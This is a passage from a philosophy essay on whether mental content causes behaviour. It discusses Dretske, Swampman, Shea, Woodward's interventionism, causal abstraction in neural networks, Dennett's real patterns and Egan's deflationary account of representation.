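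This also deals with a problem Kubota raises. The pigeon could presumably see that the lamp was red before its training, so it learns that pecking is rewarded when the lamp is red, not how to represent red. But to accept this defence, Dretske would have to give up the claim that beliefs get their content only from the individual's own learning. The defence also leaves the timing problem unsolved, because natural selection would have favoured the system for what its states indicated before those states had the function of indicating it.

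Ludwig's other main objection is that beliefs do not have fixed effects. A man who believes that you have insulted him may insult you back, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on his other beliefs and desires. If his belief leads to an action it has never led to before, the history of its earlier effects does not seem to explain the new action. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state to work in combination with others, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce such a flexible role. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a related complaint, that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement but not how content matters on each particular occasion. The article argues that one can extend his view of behaviour to cover particular occasions.

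Kim's exclusion argument also applies to structuring causes. Biologists can describe how shocks to the slug's tail strengthened a connection between two neurons without mentioning what either neuron indicated. According to Ludwig, Dretske later acknowledged that he had not clearly distinguished the exclusion problem from the problem of how content that depends on a person's surroundings could explain behaviour. He agreed that his account should mainly address the second.

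### A duplicate without a past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, known as Swampman, has the same brain structure as Davidson but has never learned anything and has no evolutionary history. If content depends on a history of learning or natural selection, Swampman has no beliefs, even though he talks sensibly to Davidson's friends.

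Davidson accepted a similar conclusion, writing that his replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan quotes this next to a passage from her own 1984 book, in which she denied that such a duplicate would have ideas, beliefs or hopes.

Many people find this hard to believe. *What really lives in the swamp?* describes how Swampman would respond if asked whether he would like to give up prowling swamps and become a philosopher. He would weigh the risks, the pay and the job market, just as Davidson would. Ludwig asks us to imagine discovering that someone, perhaps oneself, came into existence five minutes ago. We would still be willing to explain that person's actions by citing their reasons. A defender of Dretske may say that this example assumes what it is supposed to prove, but Ludwig thinks that how easily we can imagine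 it is some evidence against the theory.

Dretske replied by imagining a whirlwind that assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota. The needle of its fuel gauge would go up and down with the petrol, but it would not have the function of indicating how much was left, so it would not represent the level. Dretske thought we should say the same about Swampman's brain.

Millikan replies that scientists need categories whose members are alike for a reason, so that what they learn about some members will apply to others. Human beings resemble one another because of their shared evolutionary history, whereas Swampman resembles us by accident. He is therefore no better a guide to what representation is than to what *Homo sapiens* is. *What really lives in the swamp?* accepts this but proposes a different use for him. Neuroscientists sometimes study animals or patients with damage to part of the brain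 to find out whether a task depends on that part. Philosophers can similarly imagine removing the history from a case to find out whether an explanation depends on it.

The result of this test depends on what we want to explain. Suppose Swampman walks to the door. We can explain how he finds it by citing brain states that vary with the door's position, and the same explanation would work equally well for Davidson. But if we ask why those states control his legs and not his eyebrows, the answer involves evolution and learning for Davidson, and the lightning for Swampman. So removing the history does remove the explanation Dretske was interested in. Swampman is a problem for him only if explanations that cite reasons don't answer this second question. Ludwig seems right that they usually don't. Someone who asks why you opened the window wants to hear that the room was stuffy, not how you learned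 about windows.

### Explaining success and failure

Shea also relies on history, but he uses content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, as with the lost rat, rather than why a state causes a particular movement.

*Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (Shea, 2024) gives the example of a honeybee whose dance represents that there is nectar 250 metres away in the direction of the sun. Bees in two hives could perform exactly this dance, and the bees that follow it could fly off in exactly the same way, but one group might find a meadow in flower and the other a meadow mown an hour earlier. A complete description of the dances, the bees' nervous systems and their flights would not explain why only one group came back with nectar, because these were the same in both cases. The explanation also has to mention that only one of the flights ended at nectar.

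The two meadows may differ in many other ways, so Shea uses the bees' evolutionary history to justify treating the nectar as what the dance is about. Responding to this dance helped earlier bees survive and reproduce when there was nectar where they flew. The nectar therefore helps explain why bees still respond to the dance in this way. Shea calls the presence of nectar an evolutionary success condition and distinguishes it from the behaviour's function, which is an effect, such as bringing food back to the hive.

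On Shea's account, a state can represent something narrower than the range of things that trigger it. In one example, aggressive red-headed finches attack other finches at nest sites. Attacking helps when the other bird is a passive black-headed finch, which gives up the site, but not when it is another red-head, which fights back. Shea supposes that any finch will trigger a certain state in the attacker's brain. He concludes that the state represents a passive finch, because only encounters with passive finches explain how attacking helped the red-heads' ancestors. By the same reasoning, the butterfly-eating bird's state would represent noxious prey, and it would be mistaken about both viceroys and harmless monarchs. Lockery and Stich thought this result went against common sense. For Shea, it would follow from what content is supposed to explain, since turning away benefits the bird only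 when the insect is noxious.

Shea allows that an outcome can acquire the right kind of history through evolution, through learning from feedback, or by helping an organism to stay alive. On this view, Swampman would start without content but could acquire some once feedback had begun to shape his behaviour.

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts most of this explanation but thinks it does not need content. In her view, the correlations between the world, the internal states and the results explain the success, and calling the states representations only draws attention to the relevant correlations. Shea replies that treating the states as representations helps us understand why some outcomes count as successes and others do not.

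### The circularity objection

Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, raises a problem for output theories, such as Millikan's and Shea's, on which a state's effects determine its content. If a state has its content because of the part it plays in producing behaviour, its content cannot explain why it plays that part. Bernache Maldonado grants that such states have real and definite contents, but objects that these contents are a by-product of processes that would work the same way without them.

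This generalizes Ludwig's point about timing. Bernache Maldonado classifies Dretske's 1981 theory as an input theory, because in it a state gets its content from the information it carries and not from its effects. By 1988 Dretske had made content depend on recruitment, so his later account faces the objection too.

Returning to an input theory would avoid the circle, but if the bird's state were about monarchs regardless of its effects, we would still need to explain why it causes behaviour appropriate to monarchs. Dretske introduced recruitment to explain this kind of match.

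Robert Cummins and his colleagues argue that states must have content before a system learns to use them. When a neural network is learning a task, its designers count its early responses as errors and adjust its connections accordingly. Cummins and his colleagues think this makes sense only if the network's patterns of activity already mean something. Bernache Maldonado replies that the task itself can determine what counts as an error. A network learning to sort photographs of cats and dogs makes an error when it puts a cat with the dogs, whatever its internal states represent, if anything.

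Shea might say that a state acquires its content as soon as the relevant process begins. Bernache Maldonado answers that the process is then already working, so the content still does not explain it. Shea has a better reply, which is that he does not need content to explain why the process exists. The flights of earlier bees, not today's flight, determined what the dance represents. Whether today's dance is correct depends on what is in the meadow this morning. Explaining today's success by saying that the dance was correct is therefore not circular.

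The drawback of this reply is that the correctness of the dance explains why the bees came home with nectar but not why they flew where they did. They would have taken the same route if the flowers had been gone. Similarly, if a language model's states have content of this kind, the fact that it correctly represented a request as harmful could explain why refusing achieved what its training had favoured. It would not yet explain why the model refused, since it might have given the same response to a harmless request that it misrepresented as harmful.

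## Testing for causes by intervention

We can test whether a fire's heat or its smoke melts wax by producing each separately. Filling a room with smoke from a smoke machine leaves the wax solid, while an electric heater melts it without any smoke. Some philosophers base a theory of causation on experiments like this. The central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that people can potentially use causal relationships to manipulate and control things. If the theory applies to content, we could find out whether a state's content affects behaviour by changing the content and watching what the system does.

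### Woodward's criterion

The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version of this theory in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, a variable X is a cause of a variable Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while anything that affects Y by another route stays fixed. Baumgartner quotes the full definition, which is relative to a chosen set of variables, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*. X is a direct cause if changing it changes Y while every other variable in the set stays the same. If X affects Y through a chain of direct causes, only the variables outside the chain have to stay the same.

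An intervention on X is a change from outside that can affect Y only through X. Woodward gives four conditions. The intervention must change X and override X's usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with any other cause of Y that bypasses X. The smoke machine meets these conditions as long as it doesn't also heat the room. Lighting a second fire would not, because it would add heat as well as smoke.

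Since this definition of an intervention mentions causes, Woodward does not claim to explain causation in terms of anything simpler. His criterion still gives the right answer in cases that are difficult for other theories. The philosopher Michael Rescorla gives the example of a flagpole in the 3:16 interview *Bayesian Models*. We can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp does not make the pole taller. We also don't need to know the mechanism to apply the criterion. Someone can discover that heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside without knowing about molecules.

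Rescorla thinks psychologists already explain behaviour in this way. According to some models of vision, the visual system treats slow movement as more probable than fast movement, which would explain several illusions in which people misjudge how things move. Changing this assumption can make moving objects look faster. The assumption has content, since it is about speed, and neurons are not part of the explanation. A sceptic will ask whether the difference was made by the content or only by the neural state that had it.

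### The scarlet triangle and the cracked flask

Kim's exclusion argument was that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for a distinct mental property. Stephen Yablo begins his reply with a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet colour is sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's reasoning its redness is irrelevant. But the pigeon learned to respond to red, and it would have pecked at a crimson triangle too.

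Yablo argues that scarlet and red do not compete, because being scarlet is one way of being red. We should pick the cause that is proportional to the effect, the one that includes what the effect required and little else. "Scarlet" is too specific, because crimson would have worked just as well, and "coloured" is too general, because a blue triangle would not have worked. Similarly, an exact pattern of firing in Sally's brain led her to the tap, but many slightly different patterns would have done the same if each had amounted to a desire for water. Her desire therefore seems to be the proportional cause.

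This argument supports content only if nothing else unites the patterns in Sally's brain. Red is a less specific colour than scarlet, and a less specific neural property, such as a certain level of activity in a group of cells, might likewise unite the patterns. Proportionality can even count against content that depends on a person's surroundings. Oscar, the man on Earth in Putnam's story, would have reached for the glass even if his belief had been about the other planet's XYZ. The fact that his belief was about H₂O is therefore too specific to count as the cause, as scarlet was.

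Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim, since in their program explanations the lower-level states do the causing. One of their examples is a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond, but if it had missed, another would have done the same. The water's temperature makes it almost certain that some molecule will crack the flask. Jackson and Pettit therefore reject the premise that a sufficient physical cause makes every other property irrelevant.

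Woodward's criterion explains why we cite the temperature. Cooling the water would have saved the flask, but removing that one molecule would not. A defender of Kim can answer that the temperature still did not break the bond. Jackson and Pettit concede this, but it is no reason to stop citing temperature, or content, in explanations.

### Baumgartner's objection

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that Woodward's theory defeats the exclusion argument. Baumgartner replies that Woodward's definitions support the exclusion argument. Suppose that a mental property M supervenes on a physical property P, meaning that M cannot change unless P does. Suppose also that M and P are distinct, that neither causes the other, and that P causes a movement, B. Baumgartner's argument runs roughly as follows.

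1. P affects B by a route that does not go through M.
2. An intervention on M must therefore leave P alone, because it must not be correlated with other causes of B.
3. But M cannot change unless P does.
4. So nobody can intervene on M in the required sense, and M is not a cause of B.

Baumgartner does not accept this conclusion. He thinks scientific investigation should settle whether mental properties have physical effects, so he takes the argument to show that one of its assumptions is false. Either Woodward's definition is too strict or M is not distinct from P. The same reasoning would also rule out many causes that nobody doubts. We cannot raise the temperature of a gas while keeping the motion of every molecule the same, but heating the gas still raises its pressure.

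Shapiro and Sober answer that a test of whether M causes B must hold fixed any common causes of M and B, but not P. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, takes a similar position and argues that exclusion arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. An experimenter can produce smoke without heat, so a good test of smoke's effects must control for heat. But nobody can change M without changing P, so controlling for P would make it impossible to test M's effects.

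Baetu argues in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* that this reply would undermine experimental method. Researchers cannot use a confounded experiment to determine which of two rival explanations is correct. Declaring that M and P are non-causally related does not rule out the rival explanation that P alone made the difference. Baetu adds that in many biomedical experiments, researchers don't hold the background fixed. They compare a treated group with a similar untreated group and allow the background to change in both. This avoids one of Baumgartner's problems, but researchers may still be unsure what their treatment changed.

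Woodward seems right that we cannot demand a test that separates M from P. But the intervention he permits changes both, so a resulting change in B does not show that M contributes anything beyond P. Shapiro and Sober accept this, because in their view M can cause B without contributing anything more.

### Changing what a state is about

A further difficulty is that we cannot change a belief's content without changing either its vehicle, the physical state that carries the content, or the vehicle's relations to other things. The motions of a gas's molecules determine its temperature, but on most theories a person's neurons do not determine what their belief is about.

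If we change the vehicle, behaviour may change, but the new vehicle might explain this on its own. Changing only the relations has no immediate effect on behaviour. When Dennett's drinks machine was moved to Panama, what its state was about changed, but it handled each coin exactly as before. Woodward's reply to Baumgartner concerned properties that cannot change while their physical basis stays the same, so it doesn't help here, where the content changed and the physical basis didn't. We can therefore hold the vehicle fixed, as we can hold heat fixed when testing the effect of smoke, and changing the content then makes no difference to the next movement.

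Most philosophers have concluded that content of this kind has no causal power in a classical computational model of the mind. Carrie Figdor, parodying Jane Austen, calls this "a truth universally acknowledged". Rescorla (2012) disagrees. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, he uses an interventionist theory of causation to defend the view that content is causally relevant.

Rescorla distinguishes original from derived intentionality, but his definition of "original" is less demanding than Searle's. In the interview, he says that a system has original intentionality if it helps to generate its own meanings, perhaps with a lot of help from evolution and its causal history. An ordinary digital computer does not help to generate its meanings. Its users could read its numbers as prices instead of temperatures without changing the computation, so Rescorla concludes that the content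 is causally irrelevant to the computation.

He thinks people are different. If someone changes a woman's desire for water into a desire for orange juice, her underlying representation has to change too, and she will behave differently. Woodward's criterion requires only that some intervention on X would change Y. So one case like this could be enough for content to count as causally relevant, even if replacing H₂O with XYZ would make no difference to her movements.

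Rescorla agrees with Searle that derived content does not explain what a computer does next, but he does not appeal to consciousness. He allows that a very sophisticated robot might be an exception.

The test may not support his distinction. If we change the record in a cash machine from £0 to £100, we change what the record represents, and as a result the machine pays out. If one such case is enough to show that content causes behaviour in people, it should be enough for cash machines too. If it is not enough, because we could have reinterpreted the record without affecting the machine, the same problem arises for Oscar, whose belief could have been about XYZ without any effect on his arm.

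Rescorla could answer by citing his view that many mental representations are "semantically permeated". A stroke on paper can stand for a number or a sheep, but a mental representation of water, on this view, could not be about something else and remain the same representation. An experimenter would then have no bare mental symbol to hold fixed while changing the content. However, a neuroscientist could still hold Oscar's neurons fixed while the content changed. Rescorla's answer therefore depends on whether psychologists are right to classify mental states by their content rather than in a way that would treat Oscar and his twin alike.

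Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, argue that content can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it. Their argument relies on indeterminacy, the fact that one physical state can realize several formal descriptions. Block's electrical gate, for example, could be either an AND gate or an OR gate. But the gate's output voltage is the same under either description, so such an account has to explain how content can be causally relevant to the output.

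### Adding three numbers

Researchers have used the idea of intervention to make precise the more limited question of whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm and, if so, which of its states correspond to the algorithm's steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) answers this question with a theory called causal abstraction.

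Let L be a low-level system, such as a network, and H a high-level algorithm. A map *t* takes states of L to states of H, and a second map, *w*, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that the maps cover,

*t*(L after *i*) = H after *w*(*i*)

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

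Suppose a network adds three numbers. We suspect that it adds the first two, stores this partial sum in a certain group of activations, and then adds the third. To test this, we can use an interchange intervention, which replaces a state with the value it would have had on a different input. We first run the network on a base input of 1, 2 and 3, where the partial sum is 3 and the output is 6. Then we run it on a source input of 4, 5 and 6, where the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. We then run the base input again, but replace the activations we think hold the partial sum with those from the source run. If we are right, the network should add 9 to the third number, 3, and output 12.

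An output of 12 would show that the state affects the answer, because the output would remain 6 if the state merely accompanied the computation. But one successful swap would not show that the state holds the sum of the first two numbers. If it held the sum of the last two, the network would add the source's 11 to the base's 1 and also output 12. A source input of 4, 7 and 10 would produce different outputs in the two cases.

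| What the swapped state holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 7, 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 14 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 18 |
| The sum of the first and third | 12 | 16 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 21 |

Researchers therefore perform many swaps and calculate how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect match over a wide range of inputs is good evidence that the state plays the role of the partial sum. This is more informative than showing that changing the state has some effect, because the algorithm predicts which effect each change will have.

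In real networks, the relevant state is often not a single neuron or group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Researchers could not match these steps to separate groups of neurons, but they found the expected causal structure when they rotated the space of activations, describing each activation by its position along new directions.

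### Nine of what?

Suppose someone uses the adding network to count apples. We could say that the swapped state represents 9 apples and predict an output of 12 apples. If the person had been counting days, we could say that it represents 9 days and predict 12 days. Both descriptions predict the same output, so we could not find out which is right by swapping states.

We cannot be sure that the network is adding unless we know what its inputs and outputs stand for. A slide rule adds two lengths, but people use it to multiply because its scales are logarithmic. Similarly, if each number *n* in the network stood for 2ⁿ, the swap that adds 9 and 3 to get 12 would multiply 512 by 8 to get 4,096, even though the causal relations among the states would be the same.

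Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content. To explain what gives content to the states in between, they adopt three conditions from earlier work by Harding. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. In the network that compares pairs, one state may carry information about whether two faces have the same expression. If experimenters set this state to "different" when both faces are smiling, it misrepresents them, and the network gives the wrong answer.

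It is harder to identify errors that the experimenters did not create. Suppose the adding network is correct except that it always treats 7 plus 8 as 16. We could say that it adds and gets this case wrong, or that it perfectly computes a slightly different function, in which 7 and 8 give 16. The second description captures the network's causal structure more accurately, but it leaves no room for error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer the simpler algorithm, addition, because it predicts more, or because the larger system treats the odd result as a mistake and tends to correct it. Both reasons rely on more than the results of the swaps.

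### Maps that fit any algorithm

A more basic problem is that a network's partial sums aren't labelled, so researchers have to search for a map that identifies them, and with enough freedom they can find whatever they want. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five conditions.

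1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and has enough steps, to fit the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

During a swap, the map turns an activation into a new list of numbers, the experimenter replaces some of these with numbers from another input, and the map then runs in reverse to produce an activation again. The swap often creates a combination of numbers that no actual input would produce. An arbitrarily complicated map can assign to each such combination an activation that makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer, even if the network never used the algorithm.

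Sutter and colleagues tested this with language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the order of the names and uses it to choose the right one. Only the larger models learned the task. Yet with a complicated, non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random, with 100 per cent accuracy. The match cannot show that these models were using the algorithm, since they could not do the task. A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, came close to a perfect match only for the largest model after full training.

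This recalls Searle's claim that his wall was running WordStar. In both cases, someone who already knows the program finds a description of the object that fits the program. Chalmers could reply to Searle that the wall would not have behaved like WordStar if someone had pressed a different key. That reply fails here because the maps also give the right results for the swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the theorem a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

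Chalmers had ruled out trivial matches by requiring a separate region of the object for each component of an automaton's state. An ordinary object would need impossibly long records to meet this requirement. But a network that preserves its whole input at every layer already has the records it needs, and the maps can mix all the neurons in a layer rather than keep the components in separate groups of neurons.

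The theorem applies only to networks that already perform the task, so it doesn't imply that a wall runs every program. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the required map. Geiger and colleagues emphasize how hard it was for Sutter and colleagues to find one, and accuracy for one algorithm in a simpler task stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The results for the sentence task show that finding a map is not always so hard.

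### Predicting what the network will do next

One solution is to allow only linear maps. A linear map such as a rotation is too simple to compute much of an algorithm itself, and later layers can easily use information that earlier layers have stored along a direction. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, which suggests that even these maps had partly learned the task. Some networks also store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a direction stores a symbol's identity and the size of the activation along it stores the symbol's position. They knew of no large language model that stored a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, but one could still be found.

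Geiger and colleagues do not think the theorem refutes their account. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map matches to it, because experimenters can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs we have not tried, or after further training, and a map contrived to fit past results will probably not help us do that.

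Sutter and colleagues found evidence for this. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which researchers used linear maps to find the steps of an algorithm in a language model, then predicted how the model would do on new versions of the task. One task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and a new version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

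This answers Searle better than the theory of causal abstraction does on its own. An observer can choose which maps to try, but not whether a map will predict the network's response to new inputs. The labels on Searle's wall give us no such predictions. We still partly decide which predictions matter, and Geiger and colleagues accept this, since they think good explanations depend on the purposes of the people who use them.

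Testing new inputs can also narrow down what a state represents. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can say whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression. If the child can immediately say whether two arrows point the same way, up or down, we have reason to think that the state behind the judgement represents sameness in general. If not, the state may represent only sameness of expression. If a network uses the same state to add apples, days and prices, the state is probably not about apples. But this inference assumes we already know that some of the inputs were about apples and others about days.

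## Content as a useful interpretation

Geiger and colleagues had to assume that a network's inputs were already about something in order to say what its inner states represent. Some philosophers think people always add content to an explanation in this way, because they find it useful. Daniel Dennett and Frances Egan both take this view, but each also holds that there is something real for the interpreter to get right, though they disagree about what it is.

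### Predicting from the intentional stance

If you throw a brick at a woman who is looking your way, she will duck. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) points out that you could never predict this by tracing the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from her eye to her muscles. You predict it by assuming that she sees the brick, does not want it to hit her and will act sensibly. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. You treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its circumstances, and expect it to act reasonably given those beliefs and desires.

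The method works on some machines too. A player who knows nothing about a chess computer's circuits can still expect it to protect its queen. One can also predict behaviour from the design stance, by assuming that a thing will work as its designer intended, or from the physical stance, by applying the laws of physics to its parts. The physical stance gives the most reliable predictions but usually requires far too much calculation.

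Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, so nobody could find it by taking the ring apart, but it is still useful in physics. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as exact but useless. He thinks centres of gravity deserve to count as real because they help us describe real forces, and he looks for a similar reason to count beliefs as real.

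### Noisy bar codes

His reason depends on what makes a pattern real. He printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, his program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars. It also added random errors in varying amounts. In one rectangle the bars are almost perfect. In two others a quarter of the dots are noise, but the bars are easy to see. The last has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

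Sending an exact copy at one bit per dot takes 900 bits. If there is a pattern, the sender can use fewer by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. The best code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits if errors flip one dot in a hundred at random, about 730 if they flip one in four, and all 900 if they flip half, in which case describing the bars saves nothing. By Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if there is a description of them shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it.

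Whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical fact, but people may have good reasons to prefer different descriptions. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and allows for errors only 5 per cent of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his bets take less work and he can make more of them. Dennett thinks both patterns can be real.

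Dennett applies this to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some small shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid although no cell moves. Mathematicians have proved that such shapes could form a universal computer, which could play chess. With the equipment to copy itself, the computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. To predict its next move, an observer could calculate the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or could work out the best move for White and expect the computer to make it. The second method would sometimes fail, since the program might play badly, but it would save an enormous amount of work. By Dennett's standard, the chess player's reasons for moving are therefore a real pattern in the cells.

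Many philosophers want a stronger realism than this. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain produces the pattern in a person's behaviour, as the program produced the visible bars by printing perfect bars and then spoiling them. Dennett made a second set of pictures to show that a pattern need not come from a cleaner one. He began with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly applied a simple rule that sharpened the contrast. Bars with fairly clean edges appeared, although no step specified an edge.

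Dennett also accepts that a person's beliefs may be indefinite. Two people could interpret the same woman for years, agree on most of her beliefs and predict her behaviour well, but sometimes make different predictions. Each would attribute their own failed predictions to noise. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

### Whether a real pattern is a cause

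Some readers of a draft thought Dennett was saying that beliefs have no effects. He replied in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has thereby discovered a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. Its colour and lettering would matter less than what passers-by take it to mean.

As a general rule this is too strong, because a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The sign is a better case because we can experiment on it, as Woodward's criterion requires. If the owner of the Tokyo restaurant writes the same offer in Japanese, more people should come in, and if she only changes the colour of the paint, about the same number should. But the sign has readers who understand it, so Searle could accept the example too. A sceptic would add that New Yorkers and Tokyoites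 have different brains, and that these differences explain who comes in. Dennett answers that a description of their brains would leave out what the customers have in common, their belief that lunch is free. This supports the pattern reading, on which content marks out a range of causes with a similar result, more than it supports the view that content does something the brain states do not.

A more persistent objection is that an interpreter can predict behaviour without explaining it. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, raises this objection against Egan's account of belief, which resembles Dennett's on this point. Saying that someone believes it is raining picks out whatever makes her take an umbrella, rather than something that makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist will ask why the description picks out the right state, and can answer that the person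 has a representation of the rain.

Dennett instead explains why the intentional stance works at all. Evolution and learning favour systems that behave sensibly, so their behaviour comes to fit rules of good reasoning that the systems do not contain, just as birds' wings fit the principles of aerodynamics. This does not identify what in the woman's brain made her duck. Finding that out requires switching from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance.

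### Egan's account of edge detection

Egan begins with the sciences that study processes inside the head and asks what content contributes to their explanations. One of her main examples in *How to think about mental content* (Egan 2013) is David Marr's theory of early vision. According to Marr, an early stage of the visual system filters the retinal image. It smooths the image by replacing the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it, with weights that follow a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. It also computes the Laplacian, which along a single row of points measures how quickly the slope of the brightness changes.

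The table shows a simplified filter applied to one row. Smoothing gives each point a weight of one half and each of its two neighbours a weight of one quarter. The output at a point is the sum of its neighbours' smoothed values minus twice its own smoothed value.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
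| Smoothed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. Later stages can use such sign changes to find edges.

The calculation does not depend on edges. The same filter could process signals from the ear, and it would compute the same function if light behaved differently. Egan says the filter's states have mathematical content, because describing a device as computing a function means treating its inputs and outputs as standing for the function's arguments and values. A theorist has to add facts about the environment to explain how the filter helps an animal see. In our environment, sharp changes in brightness that coincide at several scales usually come from physical boundaries, such as the side of a table.

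Egan counts these facts as part of the theory, along with the function, the algorithm and the structures that carry it out. She excludes the statement that a structure represents an edge, which she treats as an intentional gloss. An intentional gloss is an informal description that connects the theory to the researchers' original question, in this case how animals see what is where.

Only the vehicles, therefore, cause behaviour. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan compares them to genes, which are real even though biologists identify them by what they do and ignore much of their chemistry. She denies that she is an interpretivist like Dennett, because the vehicles have their causal roles whatever anyone says about them. She is more of a realist than he is about structures in the head but less of one about content, which she thinks depends on what the theorist wants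 to explain. She grants that content can look causally relevant, because it draws attention to some of a state's causes and effects, but she insists that "content doesn't causally explain anything". She therefore gives up the claim in O'Brien's triad that mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content.

### A textbook for two planets

Egan tells a story to show how much the gloss depends on its audience. On Earth, the states of a visual mechanism called Visua vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows instead, which helps the animals there to see. A theorist publishes a successful textbook that describes Visua as representing edges, and her editor asks for a new edition to sell on both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" fits both planets, so she invents "edgedow" to cover edges and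 shadows, and adds appendices on how edgedows relate to conditions on each planet. Readers find the book hard to use, and sales on Earth fall.

The mathematics and the mechanism are the same in both editions. On Egan's view, the theorist has replaced a convenient gloss with an awkward one, not discovered that Visua represented something else all along.

Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the argument to everyday talk about belief and to perception. In a precis for the Brains Blog, Egan summarizes its main claims as follows: no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it is about, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and people attribute content for practical purposes. According to Orlandi, the book compares beliefs to temperatures. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property,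 but the room does not contain the number. Similarly, "she believes that it is raining" picks out a set of causes in a person without implying that she has a sentence in her head. Orlandi finds the comparison illuminating but incomplete, because we can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it is not clear what the corresponding choice would be when we say what someone believes.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that scientists could find Egan's vehicles without the gloss. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with what they take to be its content, such as the onset of a cue, and then revise their ideas about both. They may decide that the timing of a cell's signals matters more than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole group of cells. Mace and Roskies think it is only a verbal manoeuvre to exclude content from a theory that researchers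 could not have built without it. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue is one of the objective facts that determine which content people assign, and is not itself the content. This seems right, since a correlation between a cell and a cue does not by itself make the cell's activity about the cue. Egan's answer also means that the theory proper contains most of the facts that realists use to explain what content is.

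### Ramsey's job description

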